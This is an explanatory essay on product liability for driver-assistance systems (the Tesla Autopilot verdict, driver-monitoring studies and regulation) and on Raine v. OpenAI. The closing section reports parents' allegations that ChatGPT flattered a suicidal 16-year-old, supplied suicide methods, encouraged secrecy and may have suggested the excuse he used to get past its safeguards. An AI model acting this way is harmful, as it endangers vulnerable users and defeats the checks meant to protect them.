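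### Why the failure-to-warn claim survived

Tesla first answered this claim by arguing that nobody has to warn people about obvious dangers, and that every licensed driver knows to watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was that a driver couldn't rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She concluded that reasonable people could disagree about whether this was obvious, given the product's name and what Tesla had said about it.

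Tesla understandably found this unfair, since a driver who watches the road as instructed doesn't need to know exactly when the brakes will fail to engage. But drivers' beliefs about the brakes affect whether they watch the road. If McGee thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, looking down for a few seconds would have seemed like a small risk. Cummings gave much the same explanation, although McGee never said this was why he reached for the phone.

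McGee had never read the manual, which was a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. It warned that the cruise control might not brake for stationary objects, especially above 50 mph, and that relying on it to avoid a collision could lead to death. In Florida, a user who hasn't read a warning normally can't blame the injury on its wording. Similar reasoning saved General Motors in the case of the overloaded water truck.

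An exception applies to users who didn't read a warning because of something the manufacturer did. Tesla supplied the manual on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that drivers had trouble getting to the warnings there. Bloom decided that a jury should consider whether this was why McGee hadn't read them. Drivers did see messages each time they engaged Autosteer, but these gave directions without mentioning injury or death, so under Florida law they counted as instructions, not warnings.

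This was the weaker of the two surviving claims. According to the plaintiffs, McGee testified that even after reading the manual, he would probably still have expected the car to stop. They offered this as a sign that the manual was inadequate, but it also suggests that making the same words easier to find would have changed very little.

Bloom dismissed two other claims. The manufacturing defect claim required evidence that this car differed from Tesla's design, but there was none. The claim over misleading statements failed because the plaintiffs themselves had never relied on those statements.

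### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable. It set compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, making Tesla's share $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

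Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla before. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. This matters for any defense based on instructions because a jury may decide that a driver who ignored a warning has only himself to blame, but the warning on Tesla's screen could protect Benavides and Angulo only if McGee obeyed it.

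### The foot on the accelerator

Tesla's most intuitive argument is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph when cruise control would have held it to 45. Tesla told Bloom that "no other car in existence would have stopped" under those conditions, because the driver was telling the car to go. Drivers would rightly be angry at a car that regularly overruled them.

But pressing the pedal didn't switch Autopilot off. Both sides agreed that it stays engaged under light pressure and that McGee never pressed harder. When a driver overrides the cruise control for six seconds, the dashboard displays a message that the cruise control will not brake. McGee got this message 66 seconds before the crash. The car kept steering for the next minute or so, even though he had overridden its automatic speed control and was on a road where, according to the manual, drivers should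 not use Autosteer. The two sides disputed whether the emergency braking was still working.

The override is therefore a good answer to the claim that the car should have braked, but not to the other two proposals. A geofence or a week's suspension would have shut off the automated steering long before McGee dropped his phone. He could still have pressed the accelerator, as Moore conceded, but he would have had to steer the car himself.

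Florida law requires juries to judge a product by the state of the art when the company made it, and Tesla argued that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a comparable car from 2019 with all the features they wanted. That is true, but the plaintiffs didn't need all of those features. GM already had a geofence, and the one-week lockout needed little more than a timer. Bloom also noted that following industry practice is evidence of a sound design but not proof.

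Tesla had a better case here than Goodrich had with its exploding tire. Several tire companies had already adopted the stronger bead, while Tesla maintained that in 2019 only GM could confine driver assistance to its design domain, though Cummings named Ford as well.

The braking proposal could still hurt the plaintiffs on appeal. Tesla argues that it should get a new trial if even one of the theories that went to the jury lacks sufficient evidence. If the court agrees, a strong case on geofencing may not save the verdict.

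### Whether liability discourages safer cars

Tesla and its supporters also argue that liability creates a bad incentive. The plaintiffs wanted a geofence and a driver-facing camera in the Model S because it had Autopilot, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that nobody claims every car needs them. Tesla could therefore have reduced its risk of being sued by selling a car with no driver assistance, a disincentive the Chamber calls an "innovation tax". If driver assistance prevents crashes, a rule that discourages companies from offering it will lead to more deaths.

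The brief adds that almost any safety feature will embolden a few people. Some drivers may go faster because they are wearing a seatbelt, and it would be absurd to hold seatbelt makers liable for that. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because by 2025, when the jury heard the case, features that were new in 2019 may have seemed ordinary, and Tesla's later one-week suspension made the earlier design look careless.

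The argument is strongest for features meant to prevent crashes. Automatic emergency braking runs in the background and requires no action from the driver. Autopilot took over part of the driving, and Tesla's manual described its cruise control as "designed for your driving comfort and convenience" and said it was not a system for avoiding collisions. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that supports Tesla in the appeal, cites data linking driver assistance with fewer crashes. But that category includes emergency braking and collision warnings, so the data can't show that automated steering saves lives on a road like Card Sound Road.

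It is also normal for a feature to create obligations. Power saws need blade guards that hand saws don't, and power saws are still sold. Under any of the plaintiffs' proposals, an attentive driver could still have used Autopilot on a highway. GM had introduced a new system with the restriction built in.

The foundation compares Tesla to Apple, which avoided liability when plaintiffs argued that its phones had induced a driver to text. The comparison is weakened by the fact that an iPhone, unlike Tesla's system, does not steer the car while its owner reads messages.

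The replies don't remove one bad incentive. If courts treat records of misuse mainly as proof of guilt, some companies may decide to keep fewer of them. The strikeout log was some of the best evidence against Tesla, and a company that had never counted strikeouts would have been harder to sue. Courts could avoid this by giving makers credit for acting on what they record. If the car had suspended McGee for a week after his first strikeout, the log would have helped Tesla's defense.

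### The appeal and the punitive damages

Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still at the briefing stage in July 2026. Punitive damages make up most of the award. Florida allows them against a carmaker only if plaintiffs prove, by clear and convincing evidence, a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom had let the jury consider them because federal crash investigators had urged carmakers to restrict such features to suitable roads, and Tesla could have done so but had not.

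Tesla's supporters rely heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a February 2025 Florida appeals court decision about another Autopilot crash. The court refused to allow punitive damages because Autopilot was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Bloom distinguished the case because it had arisen at an earlier stage, with a thinner record, and because it apparently lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. The Washington Legal Foundation answers that the plaintiff in *Banner* had asked for punitive damages only after both sides had finished gathering evidence, which undercuts Bloom's first reason. It also argues that Tesla had been improving its warnings and safeguards, and that a court shouldn't punish a company for a crash when the jury put most of the blame on the driver.

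Even if the appeals court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which puts the $200 million award well below it. Tesla's supporters say the cap should be calculated from Tesla's own share of those damages, and they cite a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that used the reduced figure. They also argue that when compensatory damages are already large, the U.S. Constitution allows punitive damages no greater than the compensatory damages.

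| If the court accepts | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's award | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| A cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| A one-to-one ratio | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $42.57 million |

Tesla also wants the compensatory damages cut, which would reduce its share to about $23 million. Without punitive damages, Tesla would owe less than the $60 million for which it could have settled, whether or not the compensatory damages are cut.

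## Driver monitoring: what happens when a car enforces the instruction to pay attention

Carmakers tell drivers who use partial automation to keep watching the road, and most also build cars that check whether they do. This monitoring lets researchers observe, over weeks, how people behave when a product reacts each time they break a rule.

### How a car checks for attention

The older method, which George McGee's Tesla used, measures torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel. The sensor registers only movement, so it counts a nudge from a knee but may miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, gives an extreme example in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On a trip that ended in a crash in Williston, Florida, the car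 detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

The newer method uses a camera pointed at the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of the eyes and head and sorts it into zones, such as the windshield, the center screen and the footwell. The driver counts as paying attention only when looking at the windshield. Ford uses a camera in the Mustang Mach-E, whose BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways.

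A camera can detect that a driver with one hand on the wheel is reading a phone in her lap, which a torque sensor would miss. It can't determine whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it. Ford's camera also isn't meant to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford has a separate feature that looks for signs of drowsiness in a driver's steering, but it works only when the driver is steering.

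When the car stops detecting attention, it starts a sequence of alerts. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which relied on torque alone:

1. A small gray icon of hands on a wheel appears on the central screen, with a flashing blue light and a message asking for a slight turn of the wheel. This stage is silent and lasts up to about 15 seconds.
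2. The icon turns red, the light flashes faster and a short tone sounds.
3. Two short tones sound.
4. A large red icon appears with a continuous tone. The car slows down, and the driver can't use Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The car sometimes skips a stage. Before the lockout, the driver can end the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it. Ford's sequence starts after the driver looks away for five seconds. It adds a chime, then a physical signal such as vibration, and finally brakes the car to about 6 mph or a complete stop.

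Alerts start gently because a sudden alarm could annoy drivers or startle them into swerving. If drivers ignore the alerts, the car slows down. Only the lockout still penalizes the driver after the alert ends.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have studied how people adapt to these systems. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 people in the Boston area who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system with a torque sensor. Cameras recorded the drivers, and analysts coded how often the drivers used their hands and eyes for something other than driving, such as holding a phone, eating or using the center screen.

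Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B after the first and group C after both. The table gives the share of highway driving time each group spent distracted in this way.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
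| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the second half of the month, their distraction with Pilot Assist was more than three times as high. Group C's drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning.

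The figures for groups A and B are less reliable than they look. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist on the highway for a total of about an hour, and group B for about 36 minutes. Group B's increase came entirely from eating, grooming and similar activities, while its use of phones and screens fell. In so little driving, a couple of people eating lunch could account for much of the increase.

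Group C drove much more, so its numbers are steadier. But the researchers had also recruited people who did more highway driving for this group, and had changed the training to stress the system's benefits rather than its limitations, as it had for the first two groups. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from the software, the drivers or the training. People may also switch on the automation because they want to eat, in which case the automation isn't the only cause of the distraction.

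IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary for the public, slightly overstates the results by presenting all three groups as more distracted with Pilot Assist. Groups A and B were more distracted only in the second half of the month, and group A's difference from manual driving was not statistically significant. Still, the NTSB cites several other on-road studies that found more distraction with partial automation, so the general pattern is probably real.

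### What drivers did after a reminder

To study the reminders, Mueller and colleagues gave a Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. Only 72 alerts went past the first, silent stage. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver caused 12 of those.

Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders that did not escalate rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated alerts fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers were letting their attention lapse more often but were more likely to end an alert before it got loud.

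Drivers were about as attentive after a reminder as before it. In the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, they spent 77% of the time looking at the road. This dropped to 56% during the reminder, because they looked at the screen where the message was, and rose to 74% in the ten seconds after it.

The alerts got drivers to put their hands back on the wheel, but often not for long. In 37% of cases, drivers took both hands off again within ten seconds of the alert ending, after an average of 1.6 seconds. By the fourth week, they were doing this about a second sooner than in the first. The share of time around each first-stage reminder that they spent looking away from the road also rose by nine percentage points, as did the share they spent doing other things.

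By the fourth week, drivers had fewer long lapses but more short ones, and the total time an alert was showing had barely changed. Multiplying the estimated rate of alerts by their estimated length gives roughly 16 minutes of alerts per 1,000 miles on Autopilot in the first week and 17 minutes in the fourth. Escalated alerts accounted for about 66 seconds of that time in the first week and 24 seconds in the fourth.

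### Learning the minimum

IIHS's president, David Harkey, attributed the result to training. If drivers learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, he said, "then that's exactly what they'll do." According to an earlier survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, regular users find reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much worse. A driver who knows that the first 15 seconds of an alert are silent and carry no penalty can use them to finish a text message.

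This explanation fits the data well, but another is possible. The drivers were also getting used to the car and presumably trusting it more, which would make them look away more often even if they didn't know how the timer worked. The study can't separate the two explanations because everyone in it drove with reminders.

If drivers do learn the minimum, that is a reason to set a better minimum. A driver can nudge the wheel while reading, whereas alerts that stop only after two seconds of looking at the road at least make the driver look. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, then two, then one, which also supports stricter monitoring because it shows that drivers respond to consequences.

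The lockout doesn't work on everyone right away. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds of a lockout. They may not have understood what had happened, since the only explanation was a line of text on the screen.

These findings come from 14 people, 12 of them men, in their first month with the car. The video didn't show where they were looking in about a third of the first-stage reminders and more than half of the escalated alerts. The analysis covered only the driving around each alert, so it doesn't show how attentive people were for the rest of the trip. The car didn't use its cabin camera to monitor the driver, but Teslas now do. The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to a 2026 Tesla, though it would be surprising if drivers had stopped learning.

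### Letting the driver steer

Another approach is to give drivers something to do so they need less policing. Some systems switch off lane-centering when the driver turns the wheel. Others allow shared or "cooperative" steering, which lets the driver move the car within its lane while the automation stays on.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed shared steering, while Tesla's and General Motors' did not. The owners watched videos of highway situations from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one video the driver was passing a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners with shared steering were 40% less likely to choose to stay hands-free there than owners without it, and 48% less likely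 when the pickup was weaving.

One plausible reason is that drivers hesitate to intervene when they would have to switch the system back on afterwards. Most owners believed their system allowed shared steering whether or not it did, so they seem to have picked up the habit from using the car, without knowing the system's rule on shared steering.

These are survey answers, and people may behave differently on the highway. The owners also chose their cars, so Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in ways unrelated to steering. It helps a little that each side of the comparison included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel.

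The NTSB cites research on systems that share steering with the driver and hold the lane slightly less precisely. Drivers can feel the imprecision and stay more engaged, but a carmaker would have to be willing to sell a system that feels slightly worse.

### From recommendations to a recall

The NTSB can make recommendations but can't enforce them. In 2017, after the Williston crash, it asked six carmakers to find a better way to check that drivers were engaged, and to stop their systems from running in conditions they weren't designed for. By March 2026 it considered five carmakers' responses to the request about driver engagement acceptable and one unacceptable.

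The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a crash in Mountain View, California, in which the driver was playing a game on his phone while the automation was on. In 2020 it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety and can force recalls, to work with SAE on driver monitoring standards that would account for foreseeable misuse, and then to make them mandatory. SAE showed little interest. NHTSA did research but had issued no standard by March 2026, when the NTSB replaced its request with a new one.

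NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 and reviewed roughly 1,000 crashes, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the document that closed the investigation, NHTSA identified the main problem as Tesla's combination of weak checks on the driver and automation with a lot of control over the car. Either might be tolerable alone, but together they make it easy to stop driving without noticing that the car still needs a driver.

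In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States. In a filing that NHTSA quotes, Tesla said that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." Tesla was describing a defect in its cars, even though drivers who misused Autopilot were by definition breaking the rules in the manual.

The remedy was a software update that, according to the Tesla news site Teslarati, added extra checks when drivers turned on Autosteer, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic signals and signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose access to Autosteer. By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

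It isn't clear that the update fixed the problem. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The agency objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. When NHTSA tested the update with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began.

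The test result is more worrying than the crashes, because a driver who wants to defeat a camera will start by covering it, and the update apparently didn't make the car respond to this any faster. Twenty crashes among 2 million cars could mean that the update failed or that it prevented many others, and nobody can tell which without knowing how far people drove. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

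### Two crashes in front of a camera

Better sensors won't prevent every crash either. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Neither driver braked. The drivers had minor injuries, but three people in the other cars died.

BlueCruise needed an attentive driver in this situation. Above 65 mph, its cruise control doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford worried that the car would brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warned drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times but didn't mention this limit.

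The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. He spent four of the last five seconds looking at the center screen, in three looks of 1 to 1.6 seconds, each followed by a glance at the road of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Ford's software classified him as attentive throughout because its five-second timer counted only continuous looking away and reset whenever he glanced at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. He may not have been trying to trick the camera, since many people glance up like this while checking a map.

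The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her facing forward, holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had another person sit in the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone. The software recorded him as looking through the windshield every time, because the phone was above the camera and out of its view.

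The system had alerted the San Antonio driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and the Philadelphia driver 26 seconds before. Each alert got the driver to look up, or at least toward the windshield, but the driver then became distracted again. Mueller and colleagues had found a similar pattern with Tesla's reminders.

The NTSB recommended that Ford count short glances away from the road that add up over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, and change the timing of its alerts. It also asked NHTSA to require monitoring with these abilities in all new cars with partial automation. But it saw monitoring as only one approach, and thought systems designed to keep drivers engaged would be stronger, because warnings and instructions had done so little.

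The NTSB also approved of some of Ford's choices, including the geofence around BlueCruise's hands-free mode.

### Ratings and rules in 2026

No federal standard in the United States tells carmakers how well driver monitoring has to work. IIHS has tried to fill the gap with ratings. To earn a "good" rating, a system must monitor both gaze and hands, stop the car if the driver doesn't respond, and not discourage the driver from steering, among other things. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In January 2026, IIHS's table still listed 14 systems, none of them rated good.

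The two Ford systems had the best driver monitoring scores in the table, though both were rated poor overall. One of them was BlueCruise, the system involved in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes.

Europe is stricter. Since 2024, the EU has required new models to have a system that warns distracted drivers, even when they are driving manually, and since July 2026 the rule has covered all new cars. Euro NCAP, a European program that rates new cars for safety, requires more for its top scores. According to the NTSB, a car must alert a driver who looks away for three seconds. It must also detect glances away from the road that add up to ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The car must be able to detect a phone held at the top of the steering wheel as well.

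The San Antonio driver looked away for an estimated 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so he would have crossed the ten-second limit. His last three glances at the road each lasted 0.4 seconds or less, so they wouldn't have reset the clock. It's unclear whether one more alert would have changed his behavior.

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now operates in Europe under UN Regulation 171, an international rule for driver-assistance systems that control steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator approved the system in April 2026, after 18 months of work and 1.6 million kilometers of European driving, and that five other EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate. Outsiders can't check the assessment because it has been confidential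 since 2024, at Tesla's request.

Drivers in Europe have to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can turn the system on. A quiz is better than an unread manual, but the evidence that training keeps drivers attentive isn't encouraging. The volunteers in both IIHS studies had about 90 minutes of personal training, including time on the road, and their attention still slipped. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the two Ford crashes or in its earlier investigations of partial automation.

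### Asleep with Full Self-Driving on

Full Self-Driving tracks the driver's eyes and head as well as steering input, so it is a test of what better monitoring can do. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show Tesla owners asleep or otherwise inattentive, 17 of them from 2026. According to Popa, owners defeat the camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps at the wheel said "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved.

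Forty-three videos can't show how common this is, and some may have been staged for an audience. But the owner's explanation makes sense. Drivers stay alert when the system makes a mistake every few minutes, but they have less and less reason to watch when it goes weeks without one, so more monitoring is needed to keep their attention on the road.

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the transportation secretary what the government would do about sleeping Tesla drivers. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes his demand that carmakers have "adequate safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuse." Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD." That seems like odd advice for someone who is falling asleep, since the automation leaves them with less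 to do.

NHTSA's investigations have mostly concerned how the system drives. In October 2025 it began examining 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, including 14 crashes, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). A year earlier it had opened an investigation into four crashes in poor visibility. An attentive driver is supposed to catch these failures, so the quality of the monitoring matters more if the automation fails this way often.

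NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), but opening an investigation does not establish that the system was at fault. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) covers a case in which the driver had overridden the automation. Better gaze tracking may not help much in a crash like that.

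### Does better monitoring prevent crashes?

None of these studies shows that driver monitoring reduces crashes. They measured drivers' glances and hand positions, and the system's alerts. Fourteen people driving 12,161 miles is far too little data to compare crash rates, and the ratings are based on a system's design, not on what happens to the people who use it.

There is slightly better evidence on whether partial automation as a whole prevents collisions. IIHS (2024) found little sign in crash records and insurance data that it does, and Harkey compared these systems to power windows and heated seats. But this evidence is about the automation, and doesn't show whether a car with good monitoring crashes less than a car with bad monitoring.

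The case for monitoring therefore depends on an inference. Other research has found that the longer drivers look away, the more likely they are to crash. Escalating alerts and lockouts seem to reduce long lapses, so they should prevent some crashes, unless the additional short lapses cancel out the benefit. IIHS admits that the net effect is hard to measure, because at some point short lapses become so frequent that the moments of attention between them do little good.

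Better data would help, because American regulators don't require cars to record whether partial automation was on in a crash, and carmakers may not hear about crashes at all. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. The Tesla recall, which gave about 2 million cars stricter monitoring, could have been a useful natural experiment. Someone with Tesla's mileage and crash records could compare the same cars before and after the update, although Tesla may have changed other things at the same time.

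Waiting for that proof would be a mistake, because crashes can hurt people who aren't using the system. The people who died in San Antonio and Philadelphia weren't using BlueCruise. But the lack of proof is a good reason not to be too confident in any particular timer or threshold.

### Annoyance, switching off and privacy

Drivers complain, with some reason, that monitoring nags them. About half of the first-stage reminders in the Tesla study went to people who already had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers learn from false alarms like these that an alert means "move the wheel" and has little to do with the road. A camera should reduce false alarms, so drivers' annoyance is more a reason to improve monitoring than to cut back on it. Some annoyance is also useful, because a lockout deters drivers only if they mind it.

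Irritated drivers may turn the system off. For partial automation this isn't much of a loss, because someone who gives up on Autopilot and steers the car is doing what the monitoring was meant to achieve, and there is no good evidence that manual driving is more dangerous. It is a bigger problem for features that do prevent crashes, such as automatic emergency braking, which Ford let drivers disable even while BlueCruise was on. It is also a problem if drivers can turn off the monitoring and keep the automation, or fool the camera with a doll's head.

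Privacy is the hardest of the three objections to answer. A gaze-tracking camera films the driver's face whenever the system is on, and the records can be used against the driver. The San Antonio car saved an image of its driver and a record of his gaze from just before the crash, and investigators used the gaze data to show that he was distracted. When drivers first activate BlueCruise, Ford asks them to agree to share data, but they can opt out later and keep using the system.

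A car can warn a driver without storing the video or sending it to anyone, but investigators need some record of what the system detected to learn whether monitoring works. They could answer most of their questions from a log of alerts, gaze zones and lockouts, without pictures of anyone's face. The log would still show in detail how a person drives, so drivers have reason to ask who can read it.

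## Raine v. OpenAI: whether breaking the terms of use is a defence

*Raine v. OpenAI* tests whether a chatbot company can defend itself by pointing out that the user broke its terms of use, when it already has the conversation on its own computers and its software can check each message for signs that the user is in danger. A carmaker, by contrast, needs a sensor or a camera to find out whether a driver is following the instructions.

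Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with it. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. No jury has heard the evidence yet, and most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the two sides' court filings.

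### What the parents allege

In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), Adam Raine's parents say his questions to ChatGPT moved from homework to his hobbies, and by late fall to his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. They allege that ChatGPT later gave him information about suicide methods, helped him plan, and encouraged him to hide his thoughts from his family. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

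The parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It stored personal details in a memory that was on by default, wrote as if it felt empathy, and tended to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them. The parents say OpenAI chose these features to keep people talking.

The parents also object to changes in OpenAI's rules for its models. Until May 2024, the rules required the models to refuse requests for content that promoted or depicted self-harm. The parents say OpenAI then instructed ChatGPT to give users who made such requests a space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, according to the complaint, the company removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked the model to "take extra care" instead, while ChatGPT continued to refuse to reproduce copyrighted books.

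The copyright comparison is effective but a bit unfair, because a suicidal person who gets a flat refusal may lose a chance to talk, while someone who can't get song lyrics loses very little. The comparison does show that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT refuse requests.

The parents' most damaging allegation is that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, yet never ended a conversation or passed one to a human reviewer. If so, OpenAI had a record similar to Tesla's log of George McGee's strikeouts, but Tesla's software at least shut Autopilot off for the rest of the drive after each one.

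### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, it attributed any harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. It pointed to its rules that users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission, that nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and that nobody may bypass its safeguards.

The company also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI accused his parents of quoting the chats selectively, and gave the court the transcripts under seal.

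The two sides disagree even about how Adam came to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards. The parents accept that he sometimes gave a false reason for his questions, but say ChatGPT had suggested it. A jury with the full transcripts could probably settle this quickly.

### Whether OpenAI could foresee the misuse

California recognizes misuse as a defense in product cases, but a narrow one. Under the state's standard jury instructions, the maker must prove that the misuse was so "highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. The Maryland rule under which Wilson Hood lost favors makers much more, because they have no duty to predict that people will violate clear warnings.

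OpenAI's own figures make it hard to call Adam's use extraordinary. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

The estimate is rough. OpenAI acknowledged that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and some of the people it counted may have been writing fiction or worrying about a friend. But even a tenth of the estimate would be 120,000 people a week.

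A better objection is that OpenAI published the estimate six months after Adam died, so it doesn't prove what the company knew in April 2025. But OpenAI had other reasons to expect that some users would be suicidal. In American government surveys, about one in five high school students say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, and OpenAI knew that students were using ChatGPT. It had also been writing rules about self-harm since 2022, and a company that forbids a use can't easily say it never expected anyone to try it.

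OpenAI has made a narrower argument in another case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman was planning. This is a reasonable reply to a claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone about a particular user, but a weaker reply to a design claim, which concerns users in general. Goodrich, for example, knew that mechanics mismatched tires and rims even though it had never heard of Roberto Martinez.

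The three rules also differ in how much they help OpenAI. The rule about parental permission has little to do with the danger, since the same replies would have been as harmful to a boy whose mother had given permission. OpenAI can answer that a parent who knew about the account might have monitored it. That is possible, but many parents would have assumed the account was for homework and seen no need to check it.

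The ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm is an even weaker safety measure, because it works only if a suicidal person chooses to obey it. Nobody designing a product for people in that state would count on that.

OpenAI's best argument is that Adam bypassed its safeguards. If he deliberately deceived the system, his conduct was similar to Hood's when he unscrewed the blade guards. No chatbot can always tell a novelist from a teenager in distress, and a company shouldn't be liable every time someone lies convincingly. But removing the guards took some effort. A safeguard that a teenager can get past by typing an excuse is much weaker, particularly if the user has talked about suicide for months on the same account. OpenAI's argument fails if ChatGPT supplied the excuse.

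The terms have limited force as a contract. California lets minors cancel most contracts they make, and Adam's parents never accepted the terms on their own behalf. The terms probably matter more as evidence of comparative fault, which a California jury would judge by the standard of a reasonable person of Adam's age. OpenAI could ask for lower damages on this ground, although its lawyers may hesitate to tell a jury what percentage of the fault was Adam's.

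### Whether 100 referrals are a warning or a safeguard

OpenAI counted more than 100 referrals from September to April. That averages about one every two days, while Adam was sending hundreds of messages a day by the end.

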